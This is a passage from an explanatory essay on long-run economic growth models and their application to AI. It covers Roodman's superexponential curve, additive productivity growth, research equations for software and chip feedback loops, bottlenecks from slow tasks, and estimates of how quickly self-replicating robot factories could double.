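In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained why population growth might have followed such a curve for so long. A new idea, unlike a field or a plough, is available to everyone once one person has had it. If each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's theory that better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. In a simple version, technology A grows at a rate c·N, where N is the population and c is a constant. Population rises until income falls back to subsistence, which makes N proportional to A^k for some constant k. Population therefore grows k times as fast as technology, at a rate of k·c·N. This is the superexponential curve with B = 1.

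Kremer also had some evidence for the mechanism besides the fitted curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, the largest and most populous region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is the order the theory predicts, though a handful of regions that also differed in climate, crops and animals can't prove much.

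The same feedback loop can work through output instead of population. Roodman gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Suppose that over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units a year. If the economy reinvests the same share over the next generation, each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Growth would not accelerate in this way if technology stayed the same or improved at a fixed rate.

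### Roodman's estimate

Roodman wrote his model in 2020 and posted the technical paper to a public archive in May 2026. He used world output instead of population and began in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people each producing $400 a year in 1990 prices. Total output was therefore $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to the curve, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything after it. He could then simulate thousands of alternative histories. The economy explodes by 3000 BCE in one of them and has still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. He estimated B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means that the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold.

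Starting from 2019, Roodman's model puts the median year of infinite output at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite in the model is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

With B = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, the formula for the time left gives 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years from 2019, so the economy would reach infinity around 2080. This is well outside Roodman's range. To reach infinity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, the economy would have needed to be growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, about twice its actual rate.

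The formula gives one date instead of a range because it leaves out the random shocks. It also leaves out a small term for steady growth or decay that does not depend on the size of the economy. Most of the gap comes from how the model estimates current growth. It uses the size of the economy in 2019 to estimate how fast an economy that large should be growing, largely from a history in which larger economies grew faster, and ignores the growth rate of recent years. The 2047 date therefore applies to a world economy that had stayed on the curve, but the actual economy had already fallen behind it.

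Roodman found this problem himself. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plainer account of the work, he refits the model to the data available before each date and checks how unusual the next figure is. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. The nineteenth century seems to have been a real break with the past, as Hanson's series of jumps implies, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the curve predicts.

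Roodman thinks that a model that predicts infinite output has left out something that becomes important later, such as natural resources or the time people take to adopt inventions. When he added resources that the economy could use up, the model's explosive growth turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look, and that AI is the most likely cause of another acceleration.

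The predicted date has also changed. Around 2000, Hanson fitted a curve of this type to his own data, and it went to infinity in 2004. Its average error was more than five times that of his growth modes.

### How much depends on guesses about the distant past

Any growth curve that starts in 10,000 BCE relies on later estimates, because nobody recorded population or output at the time. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures most of these studies use, joked that they had not often "just pulled numbers out of the sky." The figure of $400 a person is also an assumption about subsistence. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that such data can't show whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks it most likely that growth within each earlier era was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling, and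 he would be very surprised if one equation with a few constants described ten thousand years of history.

Even very poor data are enough to show that economic growth has accelerated. World output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, an average of only 0.09% a year. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the average is still between 0.07% and 0.11%, so growth of 3% a year must be recent. But these figures do not show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, and a forecast of the next acceleration depends on that.

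Roodman agreed with Garfinkel that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to help much. But he objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above 0 leads to infinity. He also complained that hardly anyone in the debate specifies how large and how random a model's errors should be. Without that specification, almost any curve can be said to fit, because whatever it doesn't explain is counted as error. This is a fair criticism of Hanson, who doesn't specify his errors in this way. However, the early figures are partly guesses, and a more rigorous method can't fix that.

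### When births stopped following income

A stronger objection is that Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, which stopped happening in the richer countries in the late nineteenth century, as families became wealthier and had fewer children. Davidson's report on explosive growth began partly as an examination of Roodman's model, but he came to put more trust in a kind of theory associated with the economist Charles Jones. In that theory, ideas get harder to find, so a steadily growing number of researchers produces only steady progress. The theory can account for both the long acceleration before 1900 and the steadier growth since, and it predicts that growth will slow once the population stops growing.

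AI could restore the missing link, because a richer economy could build more AI systems, which would have more ideas (the next section explains how this might work). That possibility makes Roodman's curve more relevant to a world that already has such systems, but it doesn't help predict when they will arrive. A forecaster who reads a date for transformative AI off the curve is assuming that the feedback loop is already running, when the arrival of AI is supposed to restart it.

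Roodman's best counterargument is that steady growth is also hard to explain. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and standard models reproduce this only because economists build in a constant rate of technological progress. Jones's theory explains the constant rate by population growth. Yet American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in output per person did not fall with it. A supporter of Jones can answer that a rising share of people went into research, which made up the difference for a while. Roodman thinks the steady period could be a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown. Two centuries is short compared with twelve thousand years, but the data for those two centuries are by far the best.

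### Growth that adds instead of multiplying

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, doubts that even the steady part of the story is right. He studies total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. Economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it grows by a constant amount:

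A(t + τ) = A(t) + b·τ

If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% forty years later, when productivity had doubled. On this account, the slowdown that Gordon attributes to weaker inventions is the normal result of expressing constant yearly gains as percentages.

Philippon fitted both models to data up to 1983 and compared their forecasts with what happened up to 2019. The additive model's forecast was close, and the exponential model's was much too high. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60% larger than the additive model's. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) repeated the comparison with American data up to 2022. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight, then adjusted the weights according to the accuracy of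 each model's forecasts. By the end, nearly all the weight was on the additive model, and most of the shift came after 1970.

Some critics think the result depends on how each model treats random errors. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* cites an analysis in which exponential growth does better over longer periods once the models are compared fairly. The objection has some merit, because shocks stay the same size in the additive model but grow with productivity in the exponential one. However, Callum Jones and colleagues also compared only the central forecasts, and the additive model still did better. They reject strong acceleration within the period but say that milder forms could also fit.

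Over longer periods, Philippon's account also has jumps. Using British income per person as a stand-in for productivity before 1930 and American productivity afterwards, he finds that productivity grew in a straight line whose slope increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. With productivity in 1930 set to 1, it rises by about 0.001 a year after the first break, 0.005 after the second and 0.042 after the third. The percentage growth rate jumps at each break and then declines. Around 1930 it rose from about 0.5% to 4%, and it is now back below 1%.

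The size of the last jump is doubtful because Philippon switches from British to American data in the same year. Joining the two series did not create the break, since the American figures alone also have one in the 1930s. But in the 2026 paper's estimates, the yearly gain rises from about 0.02 to 0.07 (with productivity in 1890 set to 1), a three- to fourfold increase instead of a ninefold one. The break of 1650 comes before the inventions of the Industrial Revolution, and Philippon suggests that people may simply have started working longer hours.

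These results conflict with Hanson and Roodman less directly than they seem to. Philippon measures productivity in the leading country, while they measure the output of the whole world, which can also grow because there are more people, more machines or poorer countries catching up. For anyone expecting another revolution, the main difference is what happens without one. Growth on Roodman's curve speeds up by itself as the economy gets larger, whereas percentage growth on Philippon's lines fades towards zero unless something raises the yearly gain. Philippon's model does not predict when such a rise will happen. Neither the additive nor the exponential model could have predicted the break of the 1930s from earlier data.

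Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, asks why computers did not cause a break and whether the next break is late. There is little basis for calling it late, since the gaps between Philippon's breaks were 180 and 100 years, and 96 years have passed since the last one in 1930. Crawford also thinks no model yet explains both the acceleration of the distant past and the slowdown of recent decades.

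A modest new acceleration would be hard to recognise at first. Philippon roughly calculates that, with growth of 2% a year and measurement errors of 1%, it takes about ten years of data to distinguish growth by a constant percentage from growth by a constant amount. With growth of 30% a year, it would take less than one year.

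## From automated research to faster science

In the past, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas supported more people, but falling birth rates weakened this loop. AI systems that can do research could restart it, because a company can add computers much faster than a country can raise and educate scientists. Whether technology would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find and how much research time is spent waiting for things other than thinking, such as experimental results.

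### The research equation

Most economic models of automated research build on an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of technology = θ·L^λ·A^(−β)

L is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once A has doubled.

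Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues looked for this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate β at 2.4 for the whole economy if λ is 0.75. Technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so steady progress needs an ever-growing number of researchers. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75/2.4 × 4%, or 1.25%.

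Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research a given computer can do. The supply of AI researchers is then computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = C·A into the equation gives

growth rate of A = θ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

If nobody adds any computers, growth speeds up when λ/β is above 1, because better software then adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the superexponential curve again, with λ − β in place of B. When λ/β is below 1, growth slows down even though machines do all the work. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

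In the table, λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| β | λ/β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 1.2 | 11 months | 5.5 months | 7 years |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.75 | 14 months | 57 months | 25 years |

Being slightly above the threshold makes a modest difference at first. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites 1.2 as a central estimate of the ratio for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. On the assumptions in the table, a thousandfold gain would take about three years at the top of that range and about two thousand years at the bottom. For the economy as a whole the ratio is only about 0.3 (0.75/2.4), so this loop can sustain itself only if software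 is a much easier field than average.

### What a predicted infinity means

Taken literally, the case with a ratio of 1.2 reaches infinite efficiency after about 12 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone who works on such models expects this. An exponential curve can describe bacteria in a dish very well until they run short of food, and a superexponential curve could be just as useful for part of an intelligence explosion. Something missing from the equation must then make growth depart from the curve before the date at which it goes to infinity.

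Ord also shows that the infinity comes partly from treating progress as continuous. In practice AI improves in steps, because developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the steps are.

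Speed can reach infinity only if each round of improvement takes less time than the last, and the times shrink quickly. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which computers double in speed in two years, and AI running on them then does all the work of the next doubling. That doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and the series ends in infinite speed after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round can get arbitrarily close to zero. A program that rewrites the instructions around an AI model may finish in seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements if the model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

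The same problem appears if one extends the table's first row. The seventeenth doubling takes three months, about as long as Davidson and colleagues say it takes to train a leading model, and later doublings take less. From then on, the equation increasingly relies on improvements that nobody has had time to build into a new system. Developers can make some changes without retraining, so training time isn't a hard limit, but it does make the smooth curve less believable.

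Ord finds it more plausible that growth would accelerate for a while as automation shortens the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. He doesn't find this especially reassuring, because AI research that ran only ten times faster would still produce a decade of progress every year.

A system with an infinite score can also have limited abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. A system that was perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work METR tests would have an infinite score, but it could still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. The research equation has a similar limitation when A stands for efficiency, because it then describes a growing number of equally clever researchers. Ord calls this a labour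 explosion and regards it as a lower bound, since real systems would presumably get cleverer as well.

### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AI could improve its hardware as well as its software. Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, describe three feedback loops and give rough odds that each would accelerate by itself once AI had taken over the work.

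| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, ways of using a trained model | Months to train a new model | 50% | 12 or 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Design of chips and of the machines that make them | Many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
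| Chip production | Mining, building and running chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, and 9 more with all the Sun's energy |

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in this order because AI companies can watch their own programmers work and test new software quickly, whereas much of the chip industry's knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices. Making chips also requires capable robots. The loops would add to each other, so they put the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% with all three. These odds leave out regulation and war.

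The evidence for the chip loop is stronger than Bloom's 18-fold rise in researchers might suggest. That rise is a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same four decades or so, transistors per chip doubled about 20 times, or nearly five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues report a similar ratio, about five, for computing power per dollar. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to put the ratio below 1. One reason for caution is that these gains also required more laboratories and equipment, which AI that only thinks would not supply.

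The estimates of how far each loop could run are much weaker. They refer to effective compute, which counts better software as though it were extra computing power. For software, Davidson and colleagues estimate a possible gain of about 12 orders of magnitude (13 in their summary, which rounds differently). They suppose that the first AI as capable as a top human expert takes 10²⁹ calculations to train, and estimate that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ while growing up, so matching the brain's efficiency would account for five of the 12. The other seven lie beyond the brain's efficiency, where there is nothing to observe. Three orders of magnitude have recently produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the software loop could produce roughly four more improvements of that size, if the relationship holds that far.

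A weak software loop would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that software gains run out after about three orders of magnitude, and that better and more numerous chips later drive a slower acceleration. Whether AI progress can accelerate without new factories determines whether very capable AI arrives before an industrial expansion or partly as a result of one.

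### A century of progress in a decade

Better AI does not automatically mean faster chemistry or medicine. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that it would, and their estimate of a century's progress in under a decade rests on five premises:

1. AI research effort grows far faster than human research effort. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the work AI could do with each unit of it about tenfold, which makes 25-fold growth overall.
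2. AI will come to equal all human researchers at the thinking part of research. They expect this within two decades, and perhaps within one.
3. AI effort keeps growing after that. In their conservative case, companies can no longer scale up training, and the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade (5¹⁰).
4. A century of progress in a decade requires much less additional effort than that.
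5. Experiments and equipment don't use up the difference.

The fourth premise comes from the research equation, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Making technology advance ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up the pace. Over ten years that multiplies effort by another 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, for a total rise of about 620-fold. If effort doubles every year instead of jumping at the start, the total is closer to a thousandfold. The ten-million-fold rise in the conservative case would bring more than three hundred years of progress in the decade.

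This calculation does not need λ/β to be above 1. The ratio for general technology is far below 1, and progress speeds up only because the supply of AI researchers grows so quickly. If that growth stopped, ideas would keep getting harder to find and progress would slow again. The calculation also depends heavily on the second premise. A billion AI systems that can't do some essential part of a scientist's job are not equivalent to ten million scientists, and we can't tell when they become equivalent by counting computers.

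Fields where researchers spend much of their time waiting would gain least. A trial of whether a drug helps people live five years longer takes at least five years, however many AI systems designed the drug. Particle physicists need accelerators that take many years to plan and build, and chemical engineers need pilot plants. Adding AI researchers also has limited benefit in any field where each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

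MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a lot of progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for none in medicine. They also expect scientists to get more out of experiments. If laboratory time were scarce and thinking abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiment and analysing its results. AI could search old data again, and simulation could replace some tests of materials or of how drugs move through the body. To allow for the remaining delays, they require ten times as much additional effort, or about ten-thousand-fold in total, which is still a thousand times less than the increase they project in their conservative case.

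The factor of ten is a guess, and a footnote in the paper describes a much less favourable possibility, raised by the economist Phil Trammell. AI may first do the research tasks that are easiest to split up, so that each further increase in effort is less useful. A simple model of this makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of effort, instead of to effort raised to the power of 0.75. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, ten million times as much effort makes progress about 180,000 times as fast in the original model but only 13 times as fast in the logarithmic one, where growth rises from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear on this model, especially once ideas get harder to find. The choice between the two formulas matters more than any of the growth rates in their tables, and there is no history of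 research on such a scale to show which is right.

### What happens when one task stays slow

The reply about averages works only if progress in one field can make up for a lack of progress in another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one thing can replace another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. The formula is the CES one that Hanson used to combine growth modes, and an elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a = −1. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts X₁ and X₂, it becomes

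output = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If both amounts start at 1, output is 1. Making the first task ten times as productive raises output to 1.82. Making it infinitely productive, so that X₁ is infinite, raises output only to 2. The first tenfold increase therefore provides 82% of the possible gain, and all further increases together can add only 0.18 to output.

If there are many equally important tasks and the elasticity is the same, making a share s of them free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Making 90% of the tasks free increases output tenfold, and making 99% free increases it a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so by this formula unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

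These figures assume that people stay in their old jobs. In the two-task example, if everyone who did the free task moved to the other one and was equally good at it, X₂ would double and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. If 90% of many tasks became free, moving people in the same way could raise output a hundredfold. But programmers can't easily become surgeons, and moving them into a laboratory doesn't help much if the laboratory is short of microscopes.

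AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that AI can greatly speed up one step of research without removing the work that follows. It has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that determining them in laboratories would have taken millions of researcher-years. To develop a drug, researchers still have to find a compound that affects the protein, make it, and test it in animals and people.

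Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate greatly only once machines do the vast majority of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on the same essay and notes that Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly. He doubts that this will quickly affect the rest of the economy.

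In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model to estimate the delay. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown 87% less between then and 2023. Automation helps mainly because machines improve faster than people, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. In their model, automation also helps produce new ideas, which make further automation possible.

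They then run the model forward in two ways. If AI continues the general pattern of American automation, growth accelerates, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Both versions have weak links, so whether growth explodes depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Past automation may be a poor guide to that pace for AI that can learn almost any job.

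The exact dates deserve little confidence. Jones and Tonetti label their draft of 29 March preliminary and warn that "the numbers may change", and they already have. Eighteen days earlier, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cited figures from the paper that put output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. A summary of Jones and Tonetti's talk at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, gives a delay of 75 years. They also used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call heroic.

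The bottleneck argument is a strong reason to doubt that clever software alone will transform the economy within a few years. It is weaker as a claim about the long run, because a scarce task becomes very valuable, which gives companies a powerful reason to automate it. Weak links should only delay the acceleration if AI and robots eventually do every part of research, but they should keep growth within limits if a few tasks will always need people or always take a fixed amount of time.

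### How strong the loop is now

AI already writes code and runs experiments for the companies that develop it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further algorithms. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the product of the strengths of these two links, adjusted for ideas getting harder to find, must exceed 1. In the simple case above, this is the same condition as λ/β > 1.

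Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold gain. By this estimate, AI speeds up AI research considerably, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

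They call the calculation rough and think the return per point has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. People may misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Faster coding also helps less if researchers then have to wait for computers to run an experiment, and past improvements in algorithms depended on ever more computing power to try them on. If limits on electricity or money slow the growth of computing power, the loop could weaken even as the models improve. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

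The speed of progress is a poor substitute for those figures. The computing needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and people did most of the research for much of that time. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derives a similar threshold, a reproduction number of 1. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. In his model, it is how much further improvement one improvement leads to in the next round of development. More money or computing power can make every round more productive without raising that number above 1, and the number can also pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary.

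The length of a round then limits how fast improvements build up. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and each round takes six months, the effect of an initial improvement takes nearly four rounds, or about 23 months, to double. Adding researchers can't reduce that time unless it also shortens the round.

Burtsev's model also suggests that measuring one company at a time could miss the threshold. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains 0.4 from the other's published research and products. The number for the pair is then 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone, at least until ideas became too hard to find.

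Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for science in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most other work requires. An AI system can test a change to a training program quickly and get a clear score, which makes that kind of work easy to practise. The same system might be far less useful to a chemist whose experiments take six months.

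## From faster science to factories that build factories

AI that can only think still has to wait for people to build laboratories, chip factories and power stations at human speed. Robots that could do the building would remove that limit, especially if some of the factories they built made more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots run whole factories, and finally very small machines do the building. They call the paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

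### Why machines become the scarce input

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model output as depending on two inputs, physical capital and thinking. Physical capital includes buildings, ordinary machines, robots and computers, and the thinking can come from people or AI. They assume that neither input can do much without the other, as in the two-task formula from the previous section. If that formula applied here and the two inputs started out equal, the owners of physical capital would earn half of all output. Ten times as much thinking would raise their share to 91%, and unlimited thinking would raise it to 100%. Then output could double only if physical capital doubled.

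This happens only once AI can do every essential kind of thinking, because until then people remain the scarce input. Growiec and colleagues don't measure how strongly the two inputs depend on each other, but some dependence is hard to deny, since pouring concrete takes physical work as well as planning. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate by itself, but automating research might not.

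### Better-directed workers

The first stage needs no new robots. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them and reorganise the work of whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, an estimate they get by multiplying three factors:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** Studies of mostly manual jobs imply that the best worker in a thousand or so produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, if output follows a normal distribution.
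- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average.
- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** People whose office work AI has taken over would move into physical jobs.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to ten, and it offers no data for the last factor. One commenter doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Another thought the first factor might be too low, since the best workers may be further above average than a normal distribution allows.

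The threefold gain from better-run firms also looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates a related gain in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In American manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gaps between plants, because the rest come from things like location, pricing and measurement error. His estimate is much lower than threefold, though the two measure somewhat different things. None of the three factors adds machines or materials, and workers producing ten times as much would soon run short of them.

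### Robots that make robots

The second stage begins when machines can do all the physical work of making more machines. A network of factories, making parts for machines that make other parts, could reproduce as a whole, though a single robot probably wouldn't copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the first doubling would take with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to direct it.

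Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add about $2.6 trillion of value (the note misprints both figures as billions). If all of that value were new factories and machines, the stock would double in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1, years. This ignores the cost of human labour, roughly half the total, but they expect running the factories day and night to make up for it. They then suppose that better management by AI cuts the time by a factor of two to four, which gives a year or less.

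The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's present price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots so quickly would mean building new factories just as fast. Including the cost of those factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year.

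The agreement between the two methods isn't very reassuring, because each depends on a large adjustment that nobody has measured. The note also gives inconsistent estimates for the first doubling, about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of an appendix. For comparison, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, and sales of popular products such as solar panels and smartphones have at times doubled every two years.

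Both methods also leave out consumption. *The Industrial Explosion* implicitly assumes that people reinvest everything the robots make, as one author acknowledged in reply to comments. People now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

### How learning speeds up the doublings

If robot technology stayed the same, the number of robots would grow at a steady rate, but producers usually get better at making things. When the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable experience curve for robots, so they used figures from other industries. Production has to double between 1 and 2.5 times to halve the cost of computer hardware, and between 2 and 10 times for energy technologies. For the whole economy they use a figure of about three,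 based on Bloom and Jones's work on research effort, which is roughly the inverse of the economy-wide ratio of 0.3 from the previous section. They settle on a range of one to five doublings for robots (a later section covers how well such curves predict costs).

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the tenth takes six or seven weeks. Together, the ten doublings produce a 1,024-fold increase in 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 years, or about 5.4 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of learning, and for a first doubling that takes five years because people consume most of the output.

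| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Ten doublings, if the first takes 1 year | Ten doublings, if the first takes 5 years | Thirty doublings, if the first takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0 years | 10 years | 2.0 years |
| Three | 5.4 years | 27 years | 6.0 years |
| Five | 7.5 years | 37.5 years | 9.8 years |
| No learning | 10 years | 50 years | 30 years |

If learning makes each doubling faster than the last, the first few doublings take up most of the time. Whether the last ones take days or hours therefore has little effect on the total, but an error in the length of the first doubling changes every figure in proportion.

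A ratio of 0.3 is enough to sustain an acceleration here, although it was far too low in software. With a fixed number of computers, all growth has to come from better software. Robots would multiply even without any learning, so any learning makes growth accelerate until something else runs short. This supports the view in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

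### Small machines and fruit flies

Small things are generally faster to build than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the third stage to involve machines that work at the scale of atoms. They use biology to estimate how fast such machines could copy themselves. Some bacteria double in hours but are probably too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains, become adults in about seven days, and can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could become 202 adults in eight days, which means doubling every 1.2 days. Rats take about six weeks. The estimate of days or weeks for the third stage comes from these animals.

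Davidson and Hadshar also check whether learning could make robots multiply this fast before they reached the Earth's limits. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If robots used as little power as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10¹⁴ of them, which would take thirty more doublings. If costs halved every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about nine hours. If they halved every five doublings, it would fall to six days, and if they halved every doubling, it would fall to less than a second. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust any experience curve extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude.

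The comparison with flies is doubtful too. Laboratory flies live on food made by other organisms and can make only more flies. Davidson and Hadshar admit that flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy, though they originally called days or weeks an upper bound on the speed of doubling. A reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. One author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong and said the estimate could err in either direction. Flies are good evidence that something complicated can copy itself within days, but a machine that can also build a steelworks may be much slower.

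### Robots in 2026

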